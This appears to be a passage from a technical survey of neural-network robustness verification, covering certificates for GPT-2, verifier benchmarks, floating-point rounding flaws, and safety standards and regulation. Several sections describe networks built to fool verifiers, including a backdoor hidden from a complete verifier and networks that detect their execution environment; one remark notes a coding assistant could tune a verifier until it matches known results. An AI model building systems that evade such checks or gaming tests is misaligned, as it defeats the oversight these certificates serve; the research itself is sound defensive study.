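Recent work applies the same techniques to small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the next token, or word fragment, predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It builds a zonotope from the slopes of the token scores at the original input, plus a remainder that must cover everything the slopes miss. Computing slopes for all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens would take too long, so the method computes them only for the 20 highest-scoring tokens and treats the rest separately.

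The guarantee covers only one prediction, within a small neighbourhood of the numbers that represent the input text. Other words have representations some distance away, so this neighbourhood may contain no other text. An answer of 100 tokens would need 100 certificates. The paper also reports that attacks changed the prediction for two certified samples. If those attacks stayed inside the certified neighbourhood, the certificates were false and the method is unsound in its present form.

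Other groups are working on sound bounds for the same purpose. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes on language models and accepts incomplete answers in order to scale. In the title of ZonoGPT, also from 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT describe it as a step "towards" enclosing the behaviour of large GPT models, but the title alone does not establish that any large model has a certificate.

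### Why the number of parameters misleads

The 2026 results show that the size of the largest network a verifier has handled is a poor measure of what it can verify, although developers often use it as one. The last column gives the number of properties that the most successful tool settled, by proof or counterexample, and excludes ACT's result on the vision transformers.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Size of the change | Average time limit | Settled |
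|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | not reported | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | from −2 to 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | small ranges | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Images under camera motion | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | about 10 micrometres | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
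| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | not reported | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties change a single value of the image. The first layer has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, so one changed value can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs. The other outputs keep their exact values and need no approximation. Properties that change the whole image are much harder, unless the change to each pixel is tiny. The 18 properties include both kinds, so settling them all doesn't imply that verifiers can certify VGG-16 at ordinary radii such as 1/255.

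The solved rates, which are not certified accuracies, also depend on the time limit and on how the images were selected. VGG-16 had twelve times as long per property as the vision transformers. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple bounds could verify, so the remaining images are harder than average.

When two networks compute the same function, one can still be harder to verify than the other. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen of George Mason University, is meant to make old benchmarks challenging again by rewriting a network so that neurons with a fixed state become unstable, without changing any output. On the ReluSplitter benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 properties, but NeuralSAT settled 108 and PyRAT 94. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters, although one learns it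 only after computing the first bounds.

Memory limits network size more directly. The weights of VGG-16 take about 0.55 GB, but linear bounds also need coefficients that relate the neurons of one layer to those of an earlier layer or to the input. A full table relating the 3.2 million outputs of the first layer to the 150,528 inputs would take 1.9 TB, while the graphics cards in the competition have 24 GB. Verifiers avoid storing most of this table by using the structure of convolutions and by skipping neurons whose state is already certain.

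Standard implementations keep the weights and coefficients on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to divide this data among several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix so that every GPU computes part of the result. Fully sharded data parallelism stores a share of the data on each GPU and assembles it when a layer needs it. These techniques raise the limit on network size but don't tighten the bounds, so a network that fits into memory may still have no useful certificate.

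### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid most of these calculations. Their designers choose layers that never stretch a change in the ℓ2 norm, for example matrices that only rotate or reflect their input. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast, so every prediction comes with the certified radius

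margin/√2.

A margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141, or about 36/255, the radius publications on these networks use most often. The calculation is the same for a network of any size, provided the stated constant is correct.

Lipschitz-bounded networks are hard to train. An ordinary network can separate two similar classes by amplifying a small difference between them, but a Lipschitz-bounded network can't. It also has to preserve differences through many layers, because later layers can't restore a difference that an earlier layer shrinks. Early versions were therefore small and inaccurate. Hu and colleagues scaled the approach to ImageNet in 2023, with a certified accuracy of about 35 per cent at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt, published in 2026, extends it to networks with one to two billion parameters and reports up to eight percentage points more certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-bounded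 networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. These networks have far more parameters than any in the verification competition. However, the approach works only for networks trained this way from the start, so it can't certify an existing model.

The same idea works for ℓ∞ with a different kind of neuron. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its corresponding weight, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most ε.

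### What one certificate costs

The computation needed per certificate matters most when a system must certify every new input. The table measures it in ordinary runs of the network, excluding training.

| Method | One certificate | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | about 2 runs | 1 run |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | on the order of one run per neuron | 1 run |
| Branch and bound | from one pass of linear bounds to hundreds of thousands or more | 1 run |
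| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 run, which also gives the prediction | 1 run |
| Randomized smoothing | usually 100,100 runs | 100 to 100,000 runs |

The entry for linear bounds is m·n, the number of neurons, because CROWN takes m²n³ operations and an ordinary run takes m·n². A graphics card does much of this work in parallel, so the running time grows more slowly than the number of operations. On the TinyImageNet network in the 2026 competition, many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took between 20 and 40 seconds.

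Suppose a camera delivers 30 images a second and one run of the network takes a millisecond. A Lipschitz-bounded network or interval propagation can certify every image as it arrives. Smoothing would take about 100 seconds per image on one processor, so keeping up would require more than 3,000 processors. Branch and bound is not guaranteed to finish in time, so it suits one-time checks of a fixed set of inputs before deployment.

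### The best certified accuracies

The most recent proofs for ordinary ReLU networks are for Kaulen's networks from 2026, which Ladner and colleagues call state of the art. Older results on CIFAR-10 are higher. In Li and colleagues' 2022 tally, Salman and colleagues reached 68.2 per cent at 2/255 with a smoothed classifier, by converting an ℓ2 certificate. Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached 40.06 per cent at 8/255 by training an ℓ∞-distance network. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model and classifier in 2022 and certified the smoothed result.

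| Data | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Kind of guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | proof | Kaulen, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 68.2% | high-confidence, smoothed classifier | Salman and colleagues, 2019 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.49% | proof | Kaulen, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.06% | proof, Lipschitz-bounded network | Bohang Zhang and colleagues, 2022 |
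| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.35% | proof | Kaulen, 2026 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | about 35% | proof, Lipschitz-bounded network | Hu and colleagues, 2023 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 71% | high-confidence, smoothed classifier | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |

The ImageNet figures are several years old, and LipNeXt has since improved on earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, so the figures are not current records. On CIFAR-10, the best figure at 8/255 comes from a network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, which suggests that architecture matters as much as the verifier.

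The 71 per cent on ImageNet is about twice the figure for the Lipschitz-bounded network, even though its ℓ2 radius is more than three times as large. But when converted to ℓ∞, a radius of 0.5 on 150,528 values allows each value to change by only a third of a brightness step. An image file with 256 brightness levels can't store such a small change, so the converted certificate covers no altered files. The original ℓ2 certificate still covers larger changes to a few pixels, such as a change of up to 127 steps in one colour value.

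## Rounding errors and software faults in verifiers

A verification method that has been proved sound can still produce a false certificate when it is run as a program. The proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. The program may also contain bugs.

### A correct proof about the wrong numbers

Networks often run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 1, neighbouring representable numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Just above 16,777,216 they are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of operations can therefore change the result. If B is 16,777,216, then (B + 1) − B gives 0, but (B − B) + 1 gives 1.

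This is enough to defeat a valid proof. Suppose the owner of the small network adds the term

1 − ((B + 1) − B)

to the score of the other class. In real arithmetic the term is zero, so the smallest margin on the square with ε = 1 is still 0.5, and a sound method may certify it. In single precision the term is 1. The margin at the centre drops from 2.5 to 1.5, which leaves the prediction there unchanged, but the margin at (1, 0) drops to −0.5. The proof holds for the network on paper and fails for the network that runs.

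Without such a trick, rounding errors are usually tiny, and they can make a certificate wrong only if the smallest margin is tiny too. Few ordinary inputs have such a small margin, but an attacker who can choose the input can search for one that does.

### Counterexamples inside certified balls

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, ran this search against MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to the solver Gurobi. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, from each data set, took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify's result was about to change. They then took the lowest-margin point that MIPVerify could find in the ball and added random changes on the order of 10⁻⁷, keeping those that lowered the margin when the network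 was actually run.

They repeated the attack for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a neural-network library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. On CIFAR-10, successes ranged from 6 of 32 images with one graphics-card routine to 25 with another, the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate. The weights were the same each time, so the attack's success depended partly on which routine ran the network.

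Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the 82 cases don't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates are false. Loose bounds gave some protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were loose by far more than the rounding error.

That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose two scores were a constant 10⁻⁷ and the output of a neuron that is exactly zero over the whole perturbation set in real arithmetic. CROWN certified it. In all five implementations, rounding pushed the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs and changed the prediction. A final layer could make the network look less suspicious by rescaling the scores to an ordinary range.

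In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a backdoor from a state-of-the-art complete verifier. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker can trigger at will. The verifier's answer differed radically from the network's real robustness. Adding very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

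Jia and Rinard reject the precaution of verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the buffer. The modified small network supports their argument. It still fails even though its real-number margin is at least 0.5 on the whole square, which looks like an ample buffer.

### Rounding in smoothing

The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, the two sets of copies may contain different numbers. For example, suppose the inputs are 0 and 1 and the noise is in single precision. A noisy copy of 1 can land near 0 only if the noise is close to −1, where machine numbers are at least 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the result is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴. A noisy copy of 0 that lands near 0 can have much finer digits. A base classifier could use these last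 digits to identify which input a copy came from and change its output accordingly.

Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, gave an example where the certified radius was 1.26 but there was an adversarial example at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. To fix the problem, they proposed a sound procedure for inputs that take only a limited set of values, such as the brightness steps of an image. It runs at essentially the same speed as the usual procedure, and its certificates were very similar for the classifiers they tested. This suggests ordinary classifiers don't depend on the last digits, although the usual procedure doesn't guarantee that.

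Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked the final step of a certificate, which compares a perturbation's size with the certified radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, they searched for rounding errors near the radius and succeeded on up to 23 per cent of MNIST images for a linear classifier and up to 15 per cent for a neural network. These figures come from the weaker of their two settings, in which computing the perturbation's size also involves rounding. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every computed number.

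### Sound for real numbers, unsound in use

Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but the resulting interval may still miss the value that the deployed network computes. Suppose a verifier evaluates the extra term of the small network as 1 − ((B − B) + 1). Every step is exact, so it correctly gets zero. The deployed network instead evaluates the term as 1 − ((B + 1) − B), where B + 1 rounds to B, and gets 1.

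Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounding a network's real-number output does not necessarily bound the output of the deployed program, in which the precision and even the order of additions may vary. They built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that bounding every possible execution is much harder computationally.

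How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. A company that accepts a network from an outside supplier because it passed a verifier has to expect such constructions. An engineer who trained the network mainly faces attacks on inputs with very small margins.

### Known counterexamples as a test

Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding, and are hard to notice when no other tool finds a counterexample to a false proof. In the 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported that all the vision-transformer properties held. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This is a further reason to doubt ACT's perfect result on the vision transformers in 2026.

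Zhou and colleagues construct networks whose counterexamples they know in advance. They draw random inputs with random labels and choose a point near a corner of the ℓ∞ ball around half of them. Training then has two conflicting aims:

- At each chosen point, the network should predict the wrong class. The pressure stops once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find.
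- Everywhere else in the balls, the network should resist attacks. Training reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds for each input, since fixing only the newest one tends to bring the older failures back.

They then attack each network from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, run a collection of other attacks, and discard every counterexample these attacks find. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, where ε was 0.2 or 0.5, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary. The failures are therefore narrow, like the spike that model queries failed to find on the small network. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these inputs has a fault.

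Three well-established verifiers have "proved" false properties of neural networks. With neuron splitting, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all ten of the false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values by its mean. Both verifiers use the library auto_LiRPA, which treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps, and so returned wrong bounds when they did. The library's developers have fixed the fault. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 10 false properties of a tanh network and 19 of 20 for vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

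The pooling fault shows that comparing tools with one another can miss errors in code they share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on the wrong answers because they computed their bounds with the same code. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither tool supported the vision transformers.

### Wrong answers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE)" on the regular track, where CE stands for counterexample. The total penalties for each benchmark show where these occurred.

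| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers 54, three other benchmarks 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | simulated image distortions 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
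| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count combines false proofs with reports of a violation that lack a valid counterexample. False proofs are more serious because they can lead a user to deploy an unsafe network, whereas a user can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it once. Agate's total comes largely from invalid counterexamples, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the step that writes them out.

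The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum don't show whether rounding errors or software faults are more common. Rounding could explain some invalid counterexamples. The single-precision number closest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so a counterexample placed at an upper limit of 0.1 may lie outside the permitted box by about 10⁻⁹. Kaulen and colleagues' report on 2025 and the report on 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT. If the 2026 listing is up to date, stricter checking or new instances are a more likely explanation than new faults in its code.

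The errors were expensive in any case. With "unknown" in place of its 94 wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

α,β-CROWN's single error occurred on a benchmark that its own team had proposed, a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. The hidden counterexamples are no longer safe from the best tools. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, compared with 13 for NeuralSAT and 7 for PyRAT.

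### When does a counterexample count?

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property that holds exactly may fail once its limits are relaxed. Under the 2026 rule, only an exact counterexample can refute another tool's proof, but a tool still receives full points if its input meets the specification exactly and the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴. The organisers compute each output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU.

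On the small network with ε = 1.24999, the property is true, with a smallest margin of 0.00002. A tool that submits the point (1.24999, 0) as a counterexample misses a real violation by that margin but still earns 10 points, the same as a tool that proves the property. The rule avoids penalizing the correct proof but also rewards a wrong answer. It also does not penalize false proofs when every available counterexample needs the tolerance.

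Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its output may differ from the real-number value. Using a single software version makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't establish which verdict is correct for a network that will run in a different environment.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points on the regular track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck does not appear in the table of incorrect results, while nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, accounts for 58 incorrect results. On this evidence, code written by an AI tool is not necessarily more faulty than code written by researchers.

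The organisers checked Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, so only its 1,947 proofs require trust in the tool. On ten benchmarks, both Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN settled every instance without a penalty, and this agreement strongly supports 965 of the proofs. But Vibecheck uses several of the same published techniques as α,β-CROWN, and the pooling fault showed that two tools can share a mistake.

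The competition can expose a false proof only where somebody finds a counterexample. Vibecheck usually finds one itself, often through an attack that ends the run before the proof code has done much. The most informative instances are therefore those where α,β-CROWN found a counterexample and Vibecheck did not. The benchmark totals imply at least 22 of these: 14 on traffic signs, 6 on SoundnessBench and 2 on malware. Vibecheck correctly returned no verdict on them. But even if they were a random sample, 22 results without a false proof would rule out only error rates above about 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

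Many of the benchmarks also date from earlier years, so developers can correct a tool until it agrees with known results. Every entrant can do this, but a coding assistant is especially well suited to it because it can run the tests and revise the code many times. A good score on new networks with hidden counterexamples would be better evidence that Vibecheck is correct than another good score on familiar ones.

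### What the remedies cost

Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If the verifier performs operations in the same order as the deployed network, in single precision, it bounds B + 1 between B and B + 2, and the small network's extra term between −1 and 1. The lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 then drops from 0.5 to −0.5, so the verifier correctly withholds the certificate.

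Accounting for rounding errors requires more computation, loosens the bounds and ties the guarantee to one implementation. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolutions or lower-precision hardware would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover. PyRAT's developers come close to this. They claimed floating-point soundness in 2025, when the tool competed using a CPU. In 2026 it competed using a GPU, and they limited the claim to CPU calculations.

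A verifier that used exact fractions would have no rounding errors, but its results would apply only to a network that also computes exactly. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that does this. They also consider quantized networks, which restrict activations to multiples of one step size and weights to multiples of another. If both steps are 1/8, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/64. Rounding to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact value, as long as the implementation's error is below 1/128. The verifier and the network then agree completely, but such networks can be hard to verify, as the binarised traffic-sign networks were in 2026.

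To guard against software faults, a verifier can output a proof along with its verdict, and a much simpler program can check that proof. For the small network at ε = 1, the proof could list the three cases from branch and bound, with the lines used in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the square and recomputes each lower bound of 0.5 in exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits, so a fault in the search cannot produce a false certificate.

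For larger networks, the proof may need hundreds of thousands of cases, with much more data in each. Zhou and colleagues say that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof in exact fractions would still apply to the mathematical definition of the network, so it would complement outward rounding rather than replace it.

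The easiest remedy is to compare a verifier's bounds with real runs of the network. ACT does this in normal operation by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that the values lie within the computed bounds. If a verifier gave neuron 1 of the small network an upper bound of 0.8 at ε = 1, the input (1, 0) would expose the fault, because the neuron outputs 1 there. The input doesn't have to violate the property, so this check can reveal a faulty layer before anyone finds a counterexample. It takes only a few extra runs, but it misses errors smaller than the slack in the bounds and mistakes in how the search combines its cases.

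## What safety standards and security critics ask of a certificate

Even when the verifier has no faults, a certificate is only one piece of evidence about a system. Standards bodies, aviation authorities and lawmakers have to decide what it shows, and security researchers dispute how much protection it gives. These groups care less about how tight the bound is than about who chose ε and whether the inputs within ε of the original resemble those the system will receive in use.

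### Three kinds of evidence in ISO/IEC 24029

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a series of documents on this subject, numbered 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview without binding requirements. Its definition of robustness is far broader than a certificate: a robust system keeps up its performance under any circumstances, including hardware failure. It sorts the methods of assessment into three groups:

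- Statistical methods run mathematical tests on specified data sets and give reproducible measurements with some level of confidence.
- Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds over a whole domain.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial.

Statistical and empirical methods both rely on observation, but statistical results are more reproducible. Two teams that measure a network's accuracy on the same noisy images should get the same number, while two experts who watch the same field trial may disagree. ISO/IEC therefore consider both methods usually necessary.

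Bound propagation and solver queries are formal methods, and a violation-rate test such as PROVERO is statistical. Randomized smoothing fits neither group well, because its certificate covers every input in a ball but is computed from random samples.

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard for formal methods. It lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking, but not smoothing. Abstract interpretation is the general theory behind interval and zonotope propagation. Reachability analysis checks whether a network that controls a system can steer it into a given set of states. With each method, the developer describes the system in an exact mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and runs the method, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

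The standard's name for what a certificate establishes is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A developer can check stability against a fixed limit or look for the largest stable domain, which correspond to a certificate at a given ε and to the certified radius. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and part 2 has several requirements:

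- Clearly defined attributes shall determine the domain, for example rotations of an image by up to 5 degrees.
- A stability criterion shall define at least the input values, the output values and the property expected. It has to apply to the whole domain and not just to a set of examples.
- A comparison between networks shall use the same task, the same domain and the same objective.

Research papers often break the comparison rule. Under part 2, a certified accuracy for an ℓ2 ball and one for an ℓ∞ ball can't be used to rank two networks, because they concern different domains. None of these requirements sets a value for ε, so a developer can satisfy them by proving stability for changes of either one brightness step or eight.

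Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025, and ISO/IEC invited comments on it from 2 February to 27 March 2026. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2025) correctly call estimates of the violation probability "not sound", but add that such methods can explore the entire input space. This overstates what sampling can do, since no feasible number of samples reaches more than a tiny fraction of the corners of a box with 3,072 dimensions.

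The draft requires an organisation to choose and justify a threshold before the test. The network counts as robust if its estimated violation probability is below that threshold. For adversarial robustness, the draft proposes measuring how often the network fails under attacks of a fixed maximum size, such as gradient attacks. Any attack can miss failures, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on the true failure rate, and a network can pass because the attack was weak.

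The draft also covers rounding. When a developer moves a network to other hardware, the assessment has to consider any changes in the arithmetic and the order of operations. Jia and Rinard exploited such differences. But the draft recommends checking for them with statistical methods, and random samples would seldom include the rare inputs at which a rounding error changes the prediction.

### A network that predicts wear in aircraft parts

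Traditional aircraft certification relies on tracing software back to its requirements. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training process and the trained network. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods to meet some of these objectives. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the report as a study of opportunities to use these methods in design assurance, especially for neural networks.

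According to EASA, the relevant objectives concern the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. A robustness certificate helps only with the trained model. It does not show whether training on slightly different data would produce a similar network.

Collins Aerospace (2023) describes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way an applicant might satisfy the authority. Its worked example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a series of measurements. Airlines could use such estimates to replace a part when it is worn instead of after a fixed number of hours.

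The network's output is a number, so there is no margin between classes. Collins also supplied networks of this kind to the verification competition, with three types of property. If f(x) is the predicted life and x0 a recorded input, they are:

- stability: f(x) stays within a stated distance of f(x0) when some measurements vary by a stated percentage;
- monotonicity: f(x) does not rise when the measurements move in the direction of more wear;
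- range: f(x) lies between two stated values whenever the inputs lie in stated ranges.

Each stability property lets 2 to 16 of a network's 400 to 800 inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent. Verifiers with access to the weights can prove such a property or find a counterexample, so the guarantee involves no probability. SobolBox's single positive verdict on these networks in the 2026 competition showed that this access matters a great deal.

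The small network shows why stability alone is not enough. Suppose its margin, 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), is the predicted life of a part, and both inputs measure wear. Within 0.1 of the centre, the prediction changes by at most 0.2, so a stability property with that tolerance holds. But when x2 rises from −0.1 to 0 with x1 at 0, the prediction rises from 2.4 to 2.5. The part appears to recover as it wears, which violates the monotonicity property but not the stability property.

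A network that always predicts the same life for every part would pass both tests. Range properties can exclude such a network because they specify what the prediction should be for a new part and for a worn one. They also don't require recorded inputs, so they can cover a whole region of operating conditions.

Later aviation work covers more applications. For its MLEAP project, EASA chose speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance. Only the ACAS Xu networks are easy for exact verifiers. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* treats the agency's concept papers on AI as the basis of its guidance, but says that several areas need further research to find practicable means of compliance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

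### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The EU AI Act covers many industries, so its requirements are general. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against manipulation of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

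Article 15 gives no norm, no ε and no acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that neither Article 15 nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form the evidence must take. A provider could submit a proof, a bound on the violation rate or the results of an attack. According to Levy and Perl, providers currently tend to submit documents about their development process, which contain no testable claims.

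The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the European Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

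Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 does not fill this gap by itself. A European committee helped prepare it, but a standard gains the legal presumption only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and even then someone would have to choose ε.

### A statistical certificate for regulators

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed that a public authority set the missing requirements, an acceptable failure rate and the perturbation set. The developer would then run the system on samples and receive a certificate if an upper bound on the failure rate was within that limit. The test needs only the system's outputs, so an outside body could repeat it after every update without seeing the weights.

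The statistical tool is RoMA, which stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. For a single input, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on random perturbed copies of the input and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
2. Check with the Anderson–Darling test whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a power transformation and test again.
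3. Calculate from the fitted normal distribution how often a wrong class would cross the failure threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen, correctly classified inputs of one class, averages the results, and bounds the error of that average using Hoeffding's inequality.

The third step allows very strong claims from few samples. Suppose 1,000 samples give a mean wrong-class confidence of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so a normal distribution would give a failure rate of about one in a billion. Without the assumption of normality, 1,000 samples with no failure support only an upper bound of 0.7 per cent on the failure rate, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution where no sample fell, and a test on 1,000 values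 cannot check that shape.

The assumption that scores can be rescaled to fit a bell curve sometimes clearly fails. In the small network, the other class scores exactly zero at a quarter of the points in a square around (0, 0), and no rescaling can make so many identical values fit a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models often fail the test when the perturbations are random typing errors.

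Levy and Perl offer two options when the values do not look normally distributed. The developer can count every case in a limited input space, which quickly becomes infeasible, or narrow the perturbation set until the values look normal. Narrowing the set weakens one of the proposal's main advantages, which is that the authority fixes the set in advance. The developer must report the regions left uncertified, but those may be the regions where the network is hardest to predict.

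The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from cases where exact answers are available. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for exact counting. It estimated a language model's robustness to typing errors at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, where the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84, even though the values were not normally distributed. RoMA estimated these common events well, but the results don't support claims about very rare ones, because an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

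Levy and Perl nevertheless use aviation's limit of one in a billion per operating hour in their case study of an automatic braking system. They divide the total among different conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. With a less strict total of one in a million, for example, if glare is present in 2 per cent of operation, the system could have a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in glare, which uses 40 per cent of the total. Its failure rate under constant sensor noise could then be at most 6 × 10⁻⁷. This is a useful way to turn a general safety target into separate tests.

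The case study reports no measurements, and the proposed test could not reach its target. With 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality leaves an error of

√(ln(100)/(2n))

for n images. Reducing this to one in a billion takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73 million years at a thousand images a second. The zero-failure formula would need only 4.6 billion independent samples, provided that none of them failed. The units don't match either. The aviation limit applies to an hour of operation, while RoMA estimates a probability per perturbed image.

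Levy and Perl list further drawbacks of their own method. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the method may reject systems that are safe enough. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which can lead to certifying an unsafe system. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the stated domain, and an authority may choose a domain that leaves out the real dangers. Industry has not adopted the tools, which also lack the decades of testing behind aviation standards.

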